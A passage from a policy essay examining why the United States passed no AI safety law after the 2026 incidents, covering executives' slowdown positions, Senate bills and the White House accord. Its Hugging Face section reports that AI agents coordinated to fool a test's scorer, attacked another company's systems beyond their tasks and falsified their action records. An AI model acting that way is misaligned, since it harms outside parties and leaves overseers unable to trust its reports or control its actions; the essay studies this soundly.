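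These disputes are also well known because they were long and public. If people who share a fear usually settle their differences within weeks, historians will have written much less about those cases, and the famous quarrels will make disagreement look more harmful than it is. An estimate of how often disagreement blocks action would have to include the quick settlements, as well as dangers that people ignored even though they agreed on the remedy.

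Zaidi and Dafoe treat even the atomic talks as a single case that one large shock could have changed, for example if Stalin had died in 1945. They recommend studying how people made their decisions rather than relying on the outcome. They also say AI differs from atomic energy in that private companies lead its development, it is already valuable throughout the economy, its dangers are harder to see, and inspectors would have more trouble verifying what a country was doing. Most of these differences would make an AI treaty harder to reach than an atomic one, though Zaidi and Dafoe also think today's great powers know more about each other than Truman's and Stalin's governments did, and have less opposed interests.

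## What the United States did after the AI incidents of 2026

The second half of 2026 tests these ideas more directly than the three historical cases do, because the alarm was about AI itself. In July hundreds of AI agents attacked another company's computers. By September the heads of four frontier companies supported a coordinated slowdown, and senators from both parties were promoting safety bills. By early December the federal government had a voluntary agreement with six companies and some deadlines for carrying it out, but no new safety law.

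### What happened at Hugging Face

People at first believed that only one or two of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) revealed the real scale on 26 August. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent parts of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and recorded reasoning.

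OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for its test of hacking skills, and each was meant to work alone. Some received impossible tasks because the test's designers had made mistakes. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents discovered that others were running at the same time, and one set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used it between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked together on ways to fool the program that scored the test. On 11 July some of them began to attack Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the scoring worked, and about 700 eventually took part.

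Nobody had told the agents to cooperate. Their recorded reasoning shows that they joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. One agent coordinated others by sending them hundreds of assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it checked, though all were minor.

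The agents did all of this only to pass a test, with no hostile aim. That should worry anyone who expects careful instructions to keep AI under control. The incident shows that a leading developer could lose control of its present agents, but it is weaker evidence that researchers will be unable to align a future superintelligence. Supporters of a halt and of pacing could therefore both cite it.

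The investigation was also a small trial of outside evaluation. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited the investigators back, the second time to fill gaps they had pointed out. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from the published report. There was also so much material that the investigators had to analyse it with AI tools, which were often unreliable. METR took no payment, apart from free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. It admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again influenced some of its decisions about wording and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this.

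Other companies had similar problems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models got into outside systems without permission during tests, and that Meta disclosed an incident of its own.

### Which executives wanted a slowdown

Within days of Amodei's essay of 12 September, most of the industry's leaders had taken a public position on slowing down. Huamani collected their statements for the Associated Press:

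| Executive | Company | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | For a coordinated slowdown, with help from governments |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | For pacing, but against stopping |
| Elon Musk | xAI | For a slowdown |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | For the direction of Amodei's plan, with details still to settle |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | For pacing and embedded evaluators, but under broader control |
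| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Against coordination, since each company should set its own pace |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | Against a coordinated slowdown and any new law |

Altman accepted that pacing would have "significant costs" but said it would be well worth them. OpenAI also promised to support international methods for deciding when development should slow or stop. Musk's entire endorsement was "Dario is right". The four supporters had agreed on a direction, which is much easier than agreeing on how slowly to go or who should enforce the limit.

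Nadella objected that control of AI could not belong to "a handful of entities" and had to include other countries, other fields and universities. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, shared the aim of safe development but thought that treating models like people made the risks worse, and he accused Anthropic of doing this with Claude. Both men accepted that advanced AI needed special care, so their disagreements were over remedies.

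Zuckerberg and Huang rejected the more basic idea that the danger called for a joint remedy, though neither said that safety was unimportant. Zuckerberg said that every company already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. Huang said market forces were enough: "we don't need any new laws, we don't need new regulations". Meta's leaders had not signed the 2023 extinction statement. It is not clear that either man was ever convinced of the danger, so their opposition does not show that people who are convinced cannot agree.

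### Three Senate efforts and no law

The AI bill most likely to become law was one that Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* on 11 September that senators differed over how far the bill should go, and that Maria Cantwell, the committee's leading Democrat, had made her concerns public. Four days later, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Democrats generally wanted stronger rules than Republicans did, but Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, described lawmakers as "all over the map" even within their own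 parties.

The talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stopped making progress by 29 September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that the two sides had not agreed on the bill and that he was frustrated. He said the committee could not take it up until the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried a faster route that day. He asked the Senate to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which approves a measure at once unless a senator objects. Under the bill, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would have set enforceable technical standards. Frontier companies would have had to adopt safety plans, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before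 release, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

Warner said the bill was as short as he could make it, and that no member of either party he had talked to thought Congress should do nothing. Cruz objected, which was enough to stop the bill.

It is hard to tell from the failed request how much support the bill had, because a single objection was enough to block it and the text did not yet have a number. Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety but objected because the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges", and wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing variety of state laws.

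At face value, the two senators both accept the danger and disagree over remedies. But for two years Cruz and the Trump administration had favoured overriding state AI laws and had treated competition with China as more important than regulation. A less generous reading is that someone with those priorities might reject every strong bill, whatever the details. One objection is not enough to tell which reading is right, though a finished bill from Cruz would help.

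Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, was interested in industry self-regulation, perhaps with a certificate like those for quality management. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves. In an article published that day, Hawley called for mandatory testing before release for national security reasons. He and Warner therefore agreed on government checks before a model's release, despite belonging to different parties. After the objection, Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

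### What the six companies signed

While Cruz was blocking the bill, Trump was having lunch with technology executives. Later on 29 September the White House published the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, whose title used the administration's new name for AI. Trump signed it, as did Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had been at the lunch.

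The signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and then list four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and use. The controls should cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
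3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board to oversee the work and receive the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They accept that turning these measures into law might eventually be sensible. But the accord creates no legal duties, and a company that ignores it faces no set penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding". When a reporter asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he said, "Because they're outstanding people."

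The accord and Warner's bill would both have put outsiders in a position to look for problems, but with very different powers:

| | White House Accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards | The companies | A federal safety board |
| Who checks | An outside auditor that the company hires | The board, at least 45 days before release |
| Reports of incidents | To the company's own board committee | To the government, within 30 days or 72 hours |
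| If a company does not comply | No set penalty | The standards are enforceable |

Outside audits can still be useful without penalties. METR's work at OpenAI was also voluntary, and it gave the public a much better account of the July attack. But OpenAI had invited METR in and let it publish. Under the accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and a company could satisfy all four layers without telling the public what the auditors found.

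Nothing in the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI. Four of the six signatory companies had leaders who supported slowing down, if Hassabis counts for Google, but the terms are closer to what Zuckerberg and Huang had asked for. The sentence about each company's responsibility is nearly Zuckerberg's position. These terms help explain how Meta and Nvidia could sign two weeks after rejecting a slowdown. If every company has to sign, the least willing one has the most influence over the terms, as in the earlier example with veto players. The accord is therefore evidence that these companies can agree on audits, but not that Meta and Nvidia changed their minds about pacing.

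Its supporters interpreted it differently from the start. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei could sign because the measures were useful and might lead to a law, while Sacks could welcome them as a reason not to pass one.

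### Trump's changing tone

On 14 September, before he hosted the companies, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (2026). On the day of the accord, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no legislation. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

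Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). For anyone who thinks alignment will take many years, this was probably a bigger setback than Cruz's objection, because an American law could not restrain Chinese developers. The planned hotline would not slow them either.

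After the accord, Trump moved from denying the danger to accepting some precautions, but he did not accept a strong law. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails" if they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026).

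The administration did sometimes interfere with AI companies. In June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, which the Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes as unprecedented. An executive order that month also led to a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In a letter of 9 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release it and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. The administration was evidently willing to have power over AI companies, but it preferred to use it case by case and in private.

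### What voters did in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. WilmerHale, a law firm, reports in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates from both parties campaigned on AI, but mostly on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

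*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judges that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local contests. But campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well, while those funded by the industry did poorly. Transformer thinks strong legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. The results give new legislators a reason to think supporting AI regulation is politically safe, but they do not show that voters favour any particular remedy for catastrophic risk.

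The votes on data centres were more decisive. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a count of 41 local measures in 10 states. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents talked about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

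These votes show that people can restrict a wealthy industry when the decision is theirs. They resemble the agreements Sunstein described, since a person who fears superintelligence and a person who fears a higher electricity bill can vote the same way. But they are a poor substitute for a safety policy, because a company can often build its data centre in another town, and a local restriction does not affect how carefully anyone trains a model.

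### Deadlines without results

On 3 December officials announced dates for carrying out the accord, after Clayton's task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Date | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| By the end of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls |
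| By the end of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls and try to convene independent board members to review compliance |

The dates are progress, since the September text had none. The promises remain voluntary, however, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. By the first deadline, more than five months after the attack on Hugging Face, a company will only need to have hired its auditor. By comparison, METR's investigators were inside OpenAI 18 days after the attack began.

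Anthropic and OpenAI will have to change little to meet the deadlines, since they had already promised in September to admit outside evaluators. Meta and Nvidia may have to change more. If so, the accord will mainly bring less willing companies closer to what the others were already doing, which is useful but much less than a slowdown.

### Four explanations for the weak result

Each of the likely explanations predicts something different after a shock that everybody can see:

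| Explanation | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Disagreement over remedies | Most powerful people want action, but their rival proposals block one another |
| Opposition from those who would pay | Companies resist expensive measures and accept cheap ones |
| A government that rejects strong regulation | No binding national rule passes, but officials elsewhere may act |
| Missing common knowledge | People reveal worries they had hidden, and action soon follows |

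The theory that common knowledge was missing fits the events of mid-September quite well. Other executives agreed with Amodei within days of his speaking, as if they had been waiting for someone to go first. Musk is an exception, since he had been warning about AI publicly for years. The theory fits later events much less well. By the end of the month, METR's report was public, several chief executives had asked for a slowdown, and Warner had told the Senate that members of both parties wanted to act, but federal law did not change. Trump's "hoax" remark suggests a different problem, because he was publicly denying the danger rather than hiding a worry that everyone shared.

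Opposition from companies that would lose money explains the content of the accord. The companies accepted internal teams and auditors, which cost little compared with the revenue they would lose by delaying a model. A slowdown would probably also reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. But Anthropic and OpenAI asked for pacing even though they also had a great deal to lose. Basu describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly raising money at about $1.4 trillion. Altman delayed OpenAI's sale of shares until the company could "make confident safety decisions". One reply is that the two companies mostly asked for limits that would also bind their rivals, which would cost them less than stopping alone. Even so, cost does not explain why Meta and Nvidia got closer to what they wanted than the companies that supported pacing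 did.

The government's attitude helps explain this outcome. Trump could have insisted on stricter terms or asked Congress for a law, but he did neither, so companies that opposed a slowdown could refuse one without risking stricter limits. California's governor faced the same incidents and the same divided experts, and signed two AI safety laws in September. California's voters and legislators differ from the country's in many ways, but its example suggests that disagreement among experts does not prevent a willing government from acting. The federal export controls in June show that the government was sometimes willing to restrict companies, but they are consistent with a rejection of general, published rules.

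The Senate provides the best evidence of disagreement over remedies. Cruz and Klobuchar both said they wanted a bill but could not agree on one. Warner, Cruz and Hawley each had a different idea of what it should contain, and state laws divided people who might have accepted similar safety tests. The bargaining models predict this pattern, but it is hard to know how much the disagreement mattered. Even if every senator who wanted a law had united behind Warner's text, it would still have needed time on the Senate floor, a majority in a House whose Speaker had promised nothing, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

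If Trump had instead promised to sign any safety bill that reached him, the senators would still have had differences to settle, but they would have had a much better reason to settle them. A senator who expects a veto gains little by giving up a favourite clause, and can please supporters by holding out for it. The government's opposition may therefore have caused some of the disagreement in Congress. The six companies, by contrast, signed their accord quickly. This fits Fearon's model, which suggests that parties have little reason to bargain hard over terms they do not expect anyone to enforce.

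On this evidence, the government's rejection of strong regulation explains the lack of a federal law better than disagreement among people who accept that AI is dangerous. The companies' reluctance to pay explains why the voluntary substitute was so mild. This judgement covers only one country over five months, which is a short time to pass a law. SB 1047 took more than six months to reach Newsom's desk, and governments needed two years to move from the Vienna Convention to limits on CFCs. Some of what looks like a failure to act may only be the normal speed of legislation, though anyone who expects dangerous AI within a year would still find that too slow.

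The new Congress will make the explanations easier to tell apart. If Democratic leaders agree on a strong bill and Trump vetoes it, the main obstacle will have been the administration. If they control both houses but cannot choose between Warner's board, Amodei's power to block models and a liability law, disagreement over remedies will look much more important than it did in 2026. If a bill passes only after companies have removed its most expensive parts, that would suggest the main obstacle was the companies that would have had to pay for them.
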